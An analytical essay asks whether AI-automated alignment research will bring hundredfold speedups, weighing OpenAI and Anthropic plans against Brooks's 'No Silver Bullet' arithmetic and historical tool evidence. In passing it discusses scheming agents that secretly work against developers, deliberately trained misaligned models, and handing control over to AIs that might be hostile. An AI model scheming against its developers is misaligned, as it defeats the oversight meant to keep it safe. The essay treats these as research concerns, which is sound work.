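# Will Automating Alignment Research Deliver the Speedups Its Proponents Expect?

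## The plan to have AI do alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and checking whether they do. Most of it now concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that developers build from these models to carry out long tasks on a computer. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The two fields share much of their code and many of their methods, but making a system more capable does not automatically make it behave better. Alignment researchers do not yet have a method they trust for systems much smarter than people.

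Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to take over a growing share of alignment research. They expect this to make the research much faster, and one of the plan's main architects has spoken of a hundredfold or even thousandfold increase in output. How realistic that is depends on how alignment researchers spend their time and which parts of their work AI can do.

### A researcher's week

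One problem in alignment research is sycophancy, the tendency of some models to agree with users who are wrong. A researcher who wants to reduce it starts by reading what others have tried, then forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the people who rated the model's answers during training preferred the flattering ones. The researcher writes code to build a test in which users state false beliefs, retrains a small model on different examples, runs the original and retrained versions through the test, and reads a few hundred of the conversations. If the scores improve, the researcher has to judge whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to contradict people, and then decide whether to run a better test, try a larger model or drop the idea.

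OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use AI, sorts research work into six phases drawn up by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Jan Leike, a leading proponent of the plan, uses a coarser division. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he separated ordinary machine learning engineering, which covers implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, from everything else, including deciding which experiments to run and what to do after finishing a paper. Leike expected the engineering to be automated anyway, because capabilities researchers need it too. The alignment team's job would be to automate the rest. He thought there was a lot of it, since alignment was still "vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

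### From a minimal viable product to Superalignment

Leike proposed the plan in 2022, while at OpenAI, as a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a software industry term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. He thought people might not be able to solve alignment completely without help, but could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to align more capable systems. He saw the main bottleneck as a shortage of talented people to pursue promising projects, and thought automation would let an organisation get more research done by using more computing power. He also relied on the idea that judging a proposal is easier than coming up with one. If so, people could pick the best of a hundred or even a million machine-written ideas.

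OpenAI adopted the idea as policy that August. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues wrote that human researchers would shift from doing research to reviewing research done by AI systems. They acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use without the solutions it was meant to find.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had already secured. The team planned to train the automated researcher using other AI systems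 to help judge its work, then search the trained system for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. As a final check, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25. Drawing on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of those people said nobody had settled whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year or 20 percent spread over four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

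This is weak evidence about whether the plan can work, because OpenAI never tried it at the promised scale. But it does show that replacing scarce researchers with compute depends on the company setting aside compute it could use for everything else it wants to train and sell.

### Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's new target

Leike took the plan with him when he moved to Anthropic, and by January 2026 he thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard evaluations mostly by itself and doing most of the transcript reading. He also mentioned an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. By that estimate, a team of 100 with the tools is worth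 as much as a team of 111 to 133 without them, which is a useful gain but far less than a hundredfold. The poll was taken around November 2025, and newer models have since surpassed the tools the managers were using.

Anthropic then tested whole-task automation. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it gave nine copies of Claude a research problem, a place to run code and a forum for sharing findings, and left them to propose and test their own ideas. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents beat the human baseline, but Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single objective score and warned that most alignment problems are far less neat. In the experiment's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that automating well-specified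 problems would give people more time for the vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement more.

OpenAI has also returned to the idea. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI noted that this could equally be an alignment researcher. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 AI could fully automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI.

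### Bootstrapping

Both companies hope that each generation of AI will help align the next, rather than expecting one system to solve alignment in a single step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, clearly sets out a version of the plan it criticises. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (secretly working against the developers). These agents then help assemble the evidence that the next generation is safe, and each generation takes on more of the research. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

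The plan is attractive because people only need an AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read, and never have to align a superintelligence themselves. Leike told Filan that such a system would first work out how to align a slightly better version of itself, which could then attempt more.

Anthropic tried a small version of this step in August 2026. It had Claude Sonnet 5 repair alignment failures in an early, largely unaligned version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 closed most of the gap between that early version and the released Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic measured the gap by test scores and did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

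One objection is that the reasoning is circular. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, raises it against the strongest argument that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, gives for training smarter models quickly, which is the need to build defences, presumably against other powerful AI. Bootstrapping avoids this circularity only if developers can trust each generation of models before they rely on it to judge the next. If they miss a flaw, later generations may inherit it. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2022, warning that AI-assisted evaluation could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

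### Assistance, delegation and handover

People use the phrase "automating alignment research" for arrangements that leave very different amounts of work to humans. Under assistance, a person runs the project and asks an AI for pieces of it, such as a script, a summary or a list of possible experiments. Under delegation, the person chooses a question and the AI does everything from hypothesis to report, as in Anthropic's April experiment, though the person still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

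Full handover removes that last check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this full deference. AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions, and people would be in trouble if those AIs turned out to be hostile. Deference can also be partial, with people trusting AIs on some tasks and doing or checking others themselves. The essay guesses that, given a good enough starting point, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over competitors. But it also says that a rushed handover would be hugely dangerous and that more time would be much better.

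The possible speedup depends on which of these arrangements is used. An assisted project can move no faster than the person running it can think, while delegation is limited by the time people need to check the AI's work. *Automation collapse*, an essay on automated safety research, argues that if the evidence that an AI-written alignment method is safe comes from experiments, people will still have to do the safety assurance, and that this work will resemble what a human-written method needs. Only handover removes people from the process entirely, and it requires the most trust. At OpenAI, people were still setting research priorities and judging results in September 2026, which places the company somewhere between assistance and delegation.

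### The numbers proponents have in mind

Leike's figures assume very thorough automation. He told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, "because then you have effectively 10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output." A researcher left with 1 percent of the work on each project can finish 100 times as many projects, and one left with 0.1 percent can finish 1,000 times as many. This holds only if the remaining tasks take a proportionate share of the time, and the tasks that are hard to automate may well be the slow ones. Leike imagined automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week in a world where AI capabilities improve from week to week. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

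A more explicit estimate, based on the world's stock of AI chips in early 2023, is that AI could do the equivalent of 1.5 million researchers' work over 15 months. In this scenario, a cautious developer with a lead over its rivals stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment. The developer has trained a model on a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year, and can use the same chips to run copies of the model that together write about 23 million tokens (word fragments) per second.

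The important assumption is that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work, and that ten streams of text can share those tokens equally. At 50 tokens per second, each stream would finish its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so the simulated researcher would work five times as fast as a person. Chips also run 24 hours a day, while people work eight, which raises the factor to 15. Each month of the developer's lead would therefore allow 15 months of research. The estimate puts the number of simulated researchers at 15,000.

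That headcount is too low given the estimate's own inputs. Ten streams at 50 tokens per second use 500 tokens per second, and 23 million divided by 500 is 46,000. The author seems to have divided by the full factor of 15, which includes the working day, instead of by five.

The estimate reaches 1.5 million by assuming a later model trained with 1,000 times the compute, in four months instead of twelve. Training it that fast takes 3,000 times the computing capacity. The model grows only about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000, because the extra compute is split equally between a larger model and more training data. Each copy needs about 32 times as much compute to run, so with 3,000 times the capacity the developer can run roughly 100 times as many copies.

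The author admitted that the figure of 100 tokens was more or less made up. If the true figure were 1,000, the total would shrink tenfold. Human supervisors might be too few or too slow to keep up, and theft of the model would immediately erase the developer's lead. The author also doubted that AI would replace whole researchers at a fixed ratio, and thought it more plausible that tasks would be automated one at a time. The last caveat is the most damaging here, because the calculation counts labour, and a million simulated researchers may make little progress if they are all waiting for someone to decide which results to believe. The calculation also uses all the training chips to run the researchers, leaving none for their experiments.

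### The sceptical argument

The main argument for expecting much less adapts what the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote about programming tools in 1986. Applied to alignment research, it has four premises:

1. The work divides into an essential part and an accidental part. Essential complexity is the difficulty that belongs to the problem itself: deciding what to build or find out. Accidental complexity comes from the tools and methods that people use to carry a decision out.
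2. Tools speed up only the accidental part.
3. Alignment research is largely essential.
4. AI is such a tool.

So the total speedup will be modest, however fast the accidental work becomes. If four-fifths of a researcher's time goes on essential work, even a tool that did everything else instantly would make the research only 1.25 times as fast.

Proponents can dispute premise 3 or premise 4. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, take "only a very small fraction" of his team's time. If that fraction were 5 percent and those decisions were the only essential work, the same arithmetic would allow a twentyfold speedup, and premise 3 would be false as a claim about hours. Proponents can dispute premise 4 by pointing to the automated alignment researcher, whose builders want it to choose hypotheses as well as test them.

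## Essential and accidental complexity in Brooks's argument

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. The project took around 5,000 person-years. Brooks (1995) recalled in *The Mythical Man-Month*, first published in 1975, that it also finished late and cost several times the estimate. Computer hardware became about a million times better value in 30 years, and managers wanted something that would do the same for software. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no comparable improvement in software was coming.

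Brooks claimed only that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. A tool that tripled programmers' productivity would not have contradicted him, nor would a tenfold gain from many innovations together, which he expected if people worked at them steadily. His forecast ran only to 1996, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on that date, and sceptics now apply it to AI.

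### Essence and accident

Brooks took the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in software itself, while accidental ones accompany its production today but aren't inherent in it. "Accidental" here means incidental rather than due to chance.

Brooks defined the essential work of programming as devising a structure of interlocking concepts, which covers what data a program keeps, how the items relate and what the program does with them. The accidental work was expressing that structure in a programming language and getting it to run within a machine's speed and memory limits. The corresponding split in research is between deciding what to investigate and carrying out the investigation.

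He gave the essence of software four properties, which a payroll program can illustrate.

- **Complexity.** A builder can put up forty identical floors, but a programmer who needs the same calculation forty times writes it once and reuses it. Making a program bigger therefore means adding different parts, and the parts interact. The rule for overtime has to work with the rules for holiday pay, sick leave and pensions, in every combination.
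- **Conformity.** Physicists can hope to find simple laws under a messy surface. The payroll programmer has to follow the tax code and each bank's file format as other people wrote them, and no redesign of the program will make them simpler.
- **Changeability.** People keep finding new uses for successful software, and it outlives the machines it first ran on. Tax rates change, and a company that buys a rival suddenly needs its payroll program to handle a second set of contracts.
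- **Invisibility.** An architect's client can spot a missing door on a floor plan. A payroll program needs one diagram for the flow of data, another for the order of events and another for which parts depend on which, and a missing case may not show up on any of them.

### The arithmetic

The time a job takes is the sum of the times its parts take, so speeding up one part doesn't shorten the others. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), Amdahl had already applied this reasoning to computers with many processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put the share of instructions that had to run one after another at about 40 percent. He thought engineers might halve that share but would probably never reduce it by a factor of three, and concluded that parallel computing could run programs at most five to seven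 times as fast.

Let *e* be the share of working time that goes on essential work, and suppose a tool makes everything else *k* times as fast. A job that used to take one hour now takes *e* hours plus (1 − *e*)/*k* hours, so the total speedup is

S = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

As *k* grows without limit, S approaches 1/*e*. This ceiling is the Amdahl bound. If something also makes the essential work *m* times as fast, the speedup becomes

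S = 1 / (e/m + (1 − e)/k)

and the ceiling rises to *m*/*e*.

| Essential share (e) | k = 10, m = 1 | k unlimited, m = 1 | k = 10, m = 2 | k unlimited, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 7.1 | 20 |

When *m* is 1, a tenfold gain requires an essential share of one-tenth or less. Brooks made the same point about accidental work, arguing that removing all of it will not make anyone ten times as productive unless it takes up at least nine-tenths of the effort.

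If half the work is essential, a tool that makes the accidental half ten times faster speeds up the whole job 1.8 times. An infinitely fast tool would raise that speedup only to 2, whereas keeping the tenfold tool and doubling the speed of the essential work would raise it to 3.3. With the tenfold tool in use, essential work takes up 91 percent of the remaining time, so the next tool for accidental work can save less.

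By the same formula, alignment researchers would have to do their essential work at least five times as fast to get a hundredfold speedup if that work takes up only 5 percent of their time, and at least 50 times as fast if it takes up half. Both figures assume that everything else takes no time.

The formula assumes that the parts happen one after another. A researcher who already does the hard thinking while an experiment runs will gain less from faster experiments than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work are independent, although quicker coding can make it easier to figure out what to build. An *m* above 1 would represent that effect.

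### What Brooks expected of AI

Brooks did not expect AI to provide the tenfold gain, although many people in 1986 already did. He thought the term "AI" covered too many unrelated techniques, and he could not see how recognising images or speech would make much difference to programmers, because the hard part of their work was "deciding what to say, not saying it."

Brooks was more optimistic about expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human experts to the facts of a case. They might suggest tests or likely causes of a bug. He thought their greatest contribution would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. But building one required finding experts who knew why they did things and turning their knowledge into rules.

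"Automatic programming" meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Brooks accepted that this worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and established rules determine which known method to use. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend the technique to ordinary software.

This part of the essay has aged worst. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, asked 16 copies of the company's model to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Carlini specified some of the design but gave no detail on how to implement it. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, which took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

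A C compiler, however, is unusually well specified. Test suites already existed, and GCC, an established compiler, could supply correct answers. Carlini still spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding environment, because agents working to a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. His experiment shows that Brooks badly underestimated automatic programming, but it provides much less evidence about whether AI can decide what to build.

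*The Specification Paradox* (2026) applies Brooks's distinction to current AI, arguing that AI can automate implementation while essential complexity stays rooted in the problem. But Brooks's definitions classify work by what it is about, so they don't rule out a machine doing the essential part. Showing that AI can do it would take separate evidence.

### Attacks on the essence

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that tools speed up only the accidental part, goes further than Brooks did. He thought people could reduce the essential work too, and recommended four ways to do it.

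Brooks's most radical proposal was to buy software instead of building it. If *n* customers use the same program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. He also proposed rapid prototyping, because clients rarely know what they want, and he thought it impossible for them to specify a modern program fully and correctly before trying some versions of it. A rough working model lets them find out sooner. He advised growing software in small steps, starting with a program that runs but does nothing useful and adding one function at a time. Finally, he urged companies to find and train great designers, since the gap between great and average designers approached a factor of ten.

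Some of these are changes in how people organise work, but prototyping depends on tools. A tool that produces a prototype in an hour instead of a month speeds up accidental work, which also shortens the essential job of finding out what the client needs.

Brooks answered his critics in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), a chapter he added to the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brad Cox, who championed building programs from reusable parts, had read him as saying there was no hope of attacking the essential difficulties. Brooks said he had never meant that, and he enthusiastically agreed with Cox that reusable parts were a way to attack them.

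Brooks also conceded that his central argument depended on the empirical question of how much of the total effort goes into representing concepts rather than devising them. He had no measurements, but he guessed that this accidental share had fallen to "about half or less" and noted that none of his critics had put it as high as nine-tenths. The programmer Dan Luu has since argued that Brooks underestimated it. If Brooks was right, a perfect tool for the accidental work would have made programmers of the 1990s at most about twice as fast.

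### Brooks's law and teams of AI copies

Brooks is also known for a law he stated in 1975, which he called an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without communicating, as in picking cotton. On a software project, experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and the manager has to divide the work again. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three workers make 3 pairs, 16 make 120 and 1,000 make 499,500.

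In Brooks's worked example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the work planned for the first month takes them two months. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months, plus the extra work of dividing up the tasks again. Five people can do only five person-months of work in the final month, so the project is still late.

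Later research qualified Brooks's law. Brooks reported in 1995 that Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had simulated late projects and found that extra people always made them more expensive but did not always delay them further. Stutzke described a real project that doubled its staff after falling behind and still met its original date. But Boehm studied 63 projects and found a limit to how far extra staff could shorten a schedule. His formula for the cheapest schedule, in months, was 2.5 times the cube root of the person-months required, and hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of that time. A job of 1,000 person-months would have a cheapest schedule of 25 months and would almost never finish in under 19.

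This bears on the plan to run thousands or millions of AI researchers at once. Copies of a model start with the same skills, so they don't need basic training, but they still have to learn the project. Each of Carlini's agents started with no memory of earlier work and spent significant time orienting itself.

They also have to divide the work. When Carlini's compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could pick a different one to fix. But compiling Linux was a single large job, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They made progress again only after Carlini split the job by having GCC compile most of the files and leaving a random remainder to the new compiler. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files.

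*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of teams of up to five agents with that of a single agent on sets of 20 programming subtasks. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before finishing the ones they depended on. Teams gained most when the subtasks were independent, as Amdahl's reasoning predicts. These were small teams on short coding jobs, so the exact figures may not apply to research.

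Larger teams of agents can do worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared a single agent that had all the information for a problem with groups that had to pool it. Pairs lost 15 to 49 percent of the single agent's success rate, and groups of 50 lost 80 to 100 percent on the harder tasks. The test forces agents to coordinate, so it is a poor guide to work they can split into independent parts.

As a remedy, Brooks favoured the "surgical team", an idea he took from the programmer Harlan Mills, in which one person does the critical work and everyone else supports them. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, built an AI version in which a coordinator assigns specialised roles and limits who talks to whom. It matched other ways of organising agents on quality and cost, but took longer.

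Brooks's law matters most when many copies of an AI system work on one interdependent problem. A thousand separate alignment experiments can run in parallel with little trouble, but working out what they show together is harder.

### Where the boundary lies

Estimating *e* requires deciding which work counts as essential. Debugging is a hard case because there is so much of it. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks recommended giving a third of a project's schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing, which included debugging. Suppose that planning is essential and coding is accidental. A tool that eliminated all accidental work could then make the project three times as fast if testing is all accidental, but at most 1.2 times as fast if testing is all essential.

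For Brooks, whether debugging is essential or accidental work depends on the bug. Fixing a mishandled memory address is accidental work, because the programmer made a mistake in representing the design. A programmer who forgot that some employees have two jobs has made a mistake in the design itself, so fixing it is essential work. If testing time is split evenly between the two kinds of mistake, removing all the accidental work would speed up development by a factor of at most about 1.7. Checking a program against its specification does not catch a design mistake that the specification also contains. Brooks thought that much of the essential work was "the debugging of the specification."

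Choosing a data structure, the form in which a program stores its information, is harder to classify. In 1986 Brooks included data sets and algorithms in the essence of software, but in 1995 he wrote that much of a program's complexity came from "the implementation itself", and gave data structures and algorithms as examples. Both can be right, because the classification depends on what the programmer takes as given. A payroll program must pay the right people the right amounts, and any data structure that achieves this will do. For someone designing a very fast database, how to store the data is a large part of the problem.

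The boundary between essential and accidental complexity can shift considerably with the goal. A manager who only wants staff paid on time can buy a payroll package and avoid most of the work of designing one. Similarly, an alignment researcher asking whether new training data lowers a model's score on an existing sycophancy test can take the test as given, and most of the remaining work is running it, but one asking whether the model has become more honest has to decide what would count as evidence.

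This makes the argument easy to misuse. A sceptic can wait to see what AI speeds up and then call that part accidental, which makes premise 2 impossible to disprove and useless for prediction. A proponent can define the job so narrowly that it includes hardly any essential work.

The computer scientist David Harel raised a related objection by imagining that Brooks had published the same essay in 1952, just before programming improved enormously. Brooks replied that nobody in 1952 could have denied that accidental difficulties took up a major part of the effort. This defence is fair but works only if people can judge the accidental share at the time. Anyone using Brooks's argument to forecast AI's effect should therefore state what they take as given and estimate the essential share before they see how large the speedup is.

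## What earlier programming tools delivered

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that tools speed up only the accidental part of the work, is partly a claim about history. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, programmers adopted a series of new kinds of tools, and sellers promised tenfold gains from several of them. If the premise is right, the big gains should have come early, when accidental work still took up most of programmers' effort, and later tools should have added less.

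The evidence on how much earlier programming tools sped up work is limited. Researchers ran few controlled experiments, mostly small ones, and companies usually measured output in lines of code, which can fall when a tool works well. Several of the best-known figures are personal estimates rather than measurements.

### The early gains

A high-level language lets a programmer write a formula much as it would appear on paper, while a compiler handles the registers and memory addresses. Brooks thought nothing else had done as much for productivity, and reported that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain. He cited no measurements, so the figure is an impression that many programmers shared. If it is right, and if the languages sped up only accidental work, that work must previously have taken at least four-fifths of the effort. Brooks expected later languages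 to achieve less because the first high-level languages had already removed the worst obstacles.

There is better evidence that time-sharing sped up programming. Programmers used to hand a job to the computer's operators and wait, often for hours, to learn whether it had worked. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from their own terminals. Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), gave twelve experienced programmers two programs to write, one to interpret algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for results. Debugging went 50 to 300 percent faster at the terminal.

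Those hours included time spent waiting, so they overstate the advantage of time-sharing if people could have done other work while they waited. Programmers also varied widely, with one taking 170 hours to debug the algebra program and another taking six, though some programmers had a terminal and others did not. The advantage of time-sharing was not statistically significant in the raw hours and became clear only after the researchers transformed the data and adjusted for coding skill.

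Their second experiment, with nine trainees, bears more directly on premise 2. Working interactively saved the trainees considerably more time than they would have spent waiting for a terminal. Sackman and colleagues suggested that people with constant access to the computer didn't have to warm up and recall the whole problem after every break. Brooks similarly argued that slow responses make programmers forget what they were thinking and lose their grasp of a complex system. Keeping that grasp is essential work by his definition, so a tool that removed an accidental delay seems to have helped people think as well. Similarly, when professionals who were not programmers used a computer to solve problems in an MIT experiment, those with time-sharing performed much better for the same cost.

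Integrated environments came next. Unix and Interlisp gave programmers shared libraries and common file formats, so that one program could easily use another's output. Two accounts describe the gains from such tools, though neither is a measurement. Brooks wrote that people perceived gains "by integral factors", meaning at least a doubling. In InformIT's *Why Do We Still Have Software Development Problems?*, a practitioner recalls that quality improved after the organisation adopted Programmer's Workbench, an early toolset for tracking versions of code, but productivity rose only marginally.

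### Promises of tenfold gains

In the early 1970s IBM began advocating structured programming, a set of practices for designing and writing programs in an orderly way. Ten years later, a review of the research found inconclusive results and no solid data on benefits. According to Brooks, the software analyst Capers Jones estimated a threefold gain, but Jones was comparing COBOL programs written ten years apart, and structured methods were surely not the only change in that time.

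Fourth-generation languages let people describe the report or database query they wanted without spelling out every step. In 1984 New Zealand's computer press reported that development in these languages was at least ten times as fast as in BASIC or COBOL. Three studies later in the decade compared them with COBOL and got very different results. In one, development ranged from 15 percent faster to 90 percent slower, while in another the new language took four to five times less effort. The researchers attributed this to differences in what the languages could do. A language already contained much of the solution to a problem that suited it, but programmers had to work around the language for other problems.

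The biggest promises concerned CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, most of which helped people analyse requirements and design systems. The consultancy Butler Cox (1991) found suppliers claiming tenfold productivity and error-free applications, while for most organisations the benefits were "proving elusive". Lauber and Lempp measured a net saving of 9 percent, because projects spent more on requirements and design but saved more than that on implementation and testing. Another study found gains of 40 percent on one project and 128 percent on a second. Users and managers in an opinion survey put the average gain at about 10 percent, though Coupe and Onodu (1997) warned that developers' perceptions of such gains are unreliable because they depend partly on what people expected of the product.

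Object-oriented programming organises a program around units that bundle data with the operations on it, which should make the units easier to reuse. The best evidence on its productivity comes from *Productivity Analysis of Object-Oriented Software Developed in a Commercial Environment* by Potok, Vouk and Rindos (1999). They compared 19 products from one IBM laboratory, 11 of them object-oriented, and found no significant difference in productivity between new object-oriented products and conventional ones. IBM's customers may still have gained from better software. In *The impact of object-oriented technology on software quality*, Capper, Colgate and colleagues looked at three other IBM projects and judged improved quality to be the greatest benefit.

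The IBM data also show how a real gain could disappear. Among the 15 products that were not simply ports from one operating system to another, a product ten times as large took only about 2.7 times the effort. Potok and colleagues suspected deadlines were responsible. The laboratory kept its teams together between big releases and set dates to suit the market, so a small release could occupy nearly as many people for nearly as long as a large one. If a team fills the time it has, the time saved by a tool will not show up in the team's productivity figures.

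By the late 1990s, measured gains from tools and methods of this kind typically fell between 5 and 70 percent, with an average of perhaps 20 to 25 percent. Some of these figures may be too low, because productivity usually drops while people learn a new tool. Brooks thought this was especially true of object-oriented programming, where a company pays to retrain its staff at the start and sees most of the benefit when it extends the program or builds a similar one. But few of the measured gains came close to what the sellers had promised.

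### Removing the task

All the tools described so far help a person do a job faster. Reuse lets a person skip the job because somebody else has already done it, and the measured gains are correspondingly larger.

At IBM, teams were significantly more productive on the four products they had moved to a new operating system, keeping most of the design and much of the code, than on the rest. Potok and colleagues also cite two experiments with students. In one, object-oriented programming raised productivity by about half when students could reuse existing code, but made no significant difference when they could not. In the other, reuse raised productivity as much as two to three times. The most favourable CASE study also involved reuse. In *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)*, Banker and Kauffman followed three pilots and twenty large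 projects at the investment bank First Boston and saw potential for tenfold gains from a tool built around reusing software.

*Managing software productivity and reuse* (Boehm, 1999) compares three strategies for the US Department of Defense: working faster with tools that automate laborious tasks, working smarter by improving the process, and avoiding work through reuse. *Barry Boehm Contributions Summary* (Selby, 2022) lists their gains as 8, 17 and 47 percent respectively, which makes the gain from reuse nearly six times that from automation. These are probably projected savings rather than observed ones, because a model of the department's software costs by Frazier, Angier and colleagues has the same three categories.

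Code reuse spread slowly. The consultant Ed Yourdon estimated that a reusable component takes twice the effort of a one-off, and Brooks thought it took three times. IBM's laboratory offered rewards for contributing reusable code but dropped the scheme because too few people took part. In 1995 Tom DeMarco, another consultant, told Brooks he was becoming very discouraged about reuse. Programmers then began publishing open-source libraries that anyone could download for free, which made the extra effort worthwhile because a single component could have a million users.

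Software reuse is the part of this history that is hardest to reconcile with premise 2. A programmer who downloads a library for parsing text no longer has to design a parser, which is essential work by Brooks's definition. Brooks knew this and recommended buying software for that reason. But reuse only helps with problems that somebody has already solved. Alignment researchers share training code and test suites, but they still have to find solutions to the field's open problems.

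### Luu's case against Brooks

Dan Luu, the programmer who thinks Brooks underestimated the accidental share, starts *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020) by arguing that to set an upper limit on future gains, Brooks had to know how much effort tools could ever save. That includes effort on problems nobody attempted in 1986 because they would have taken too much work. Even a perfect survey of how programmers spent their time that year would have missed those problems.

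Luu then reviews the kinds of tool that Brooks considered nearly exhausted. Brooks expected little more from programming languages just before scripting languages arrived, and before languages that manage memory automatically took over most programming. He also doubted that faster computers would help much, since programmers already spent most of their day thinking. But around 2000, Microsoft's Windows 2000 team could merge at most 100 changes a day into its code, or one change every 14 days for each of its 1,400 developers. Luu estimates that better version control, better testing and faster machines could still have sped up such a team at least tenfold. He also thinks that moving a large project from weekly builds to continuous ones should easily double its productivity. In 1995, Brooks had estimated that all future tools combined could achieve only that much.

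Luu's two detailed examples come from his own job. In one, he had to collect about a terabyte of logs from many machines and classify their contents. He thinks writing the download code alone would have taken more than ten times as long in 1986, and that parsing the logs, which took him a few minutes with a free library, would have taken at least an hour.

The other was to query and plot data, from a store of around 100 petabytes, on how his company's software used its computers. Each query used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. By his calculation, that would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and one source says that only 27 were ever made. Plotting the results would have taken at least a hundred times as long then. Even after all these improvements, Luu finds it unbelievable that essential complexity made up more than 1 percent of the complexity he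 had to deal with.

Luu complains that Brooks never measured the essential share of programming work, and Brooks himself called his 1995 estimate "my opinion, and that is all". Luu puts the accidental share of his own daily work far above nine-tenths. He puts it above nine-tenths even for his earlier low-level programming, which resembled some of the work people did in 1986.

### A reply on Brooks's behalf

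Luu has no measurements either. His speedups are one programmer's estimates for tasks he chose, and they depend on which steps he includes. He starts from downloading the logs, after somebody has decided that they are worth looking at and what to look for. His examples leave out such decisions, which Brooks would have counted as essential.

Large speedups on particular tasks can also add little to a whole job. Suppose a programmer in 1986 spent two hours of a 40-hour week plotting data. A tool that made plotting a hundred times as fast would have saved almost all of those two hours and made the week's work about 1.05 times as fast. The programmer might then make a hundred times as many plots, but the extra ones would probably be worth less, since otherwise someone would have paid for them before. A time speedup is how much faster a person finishes a given task, while value uplift is how much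 more useful work the person produces once the choice of tasks has changed. Luu's examples show huge time speedups on today's tasks, but the value uplift must be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

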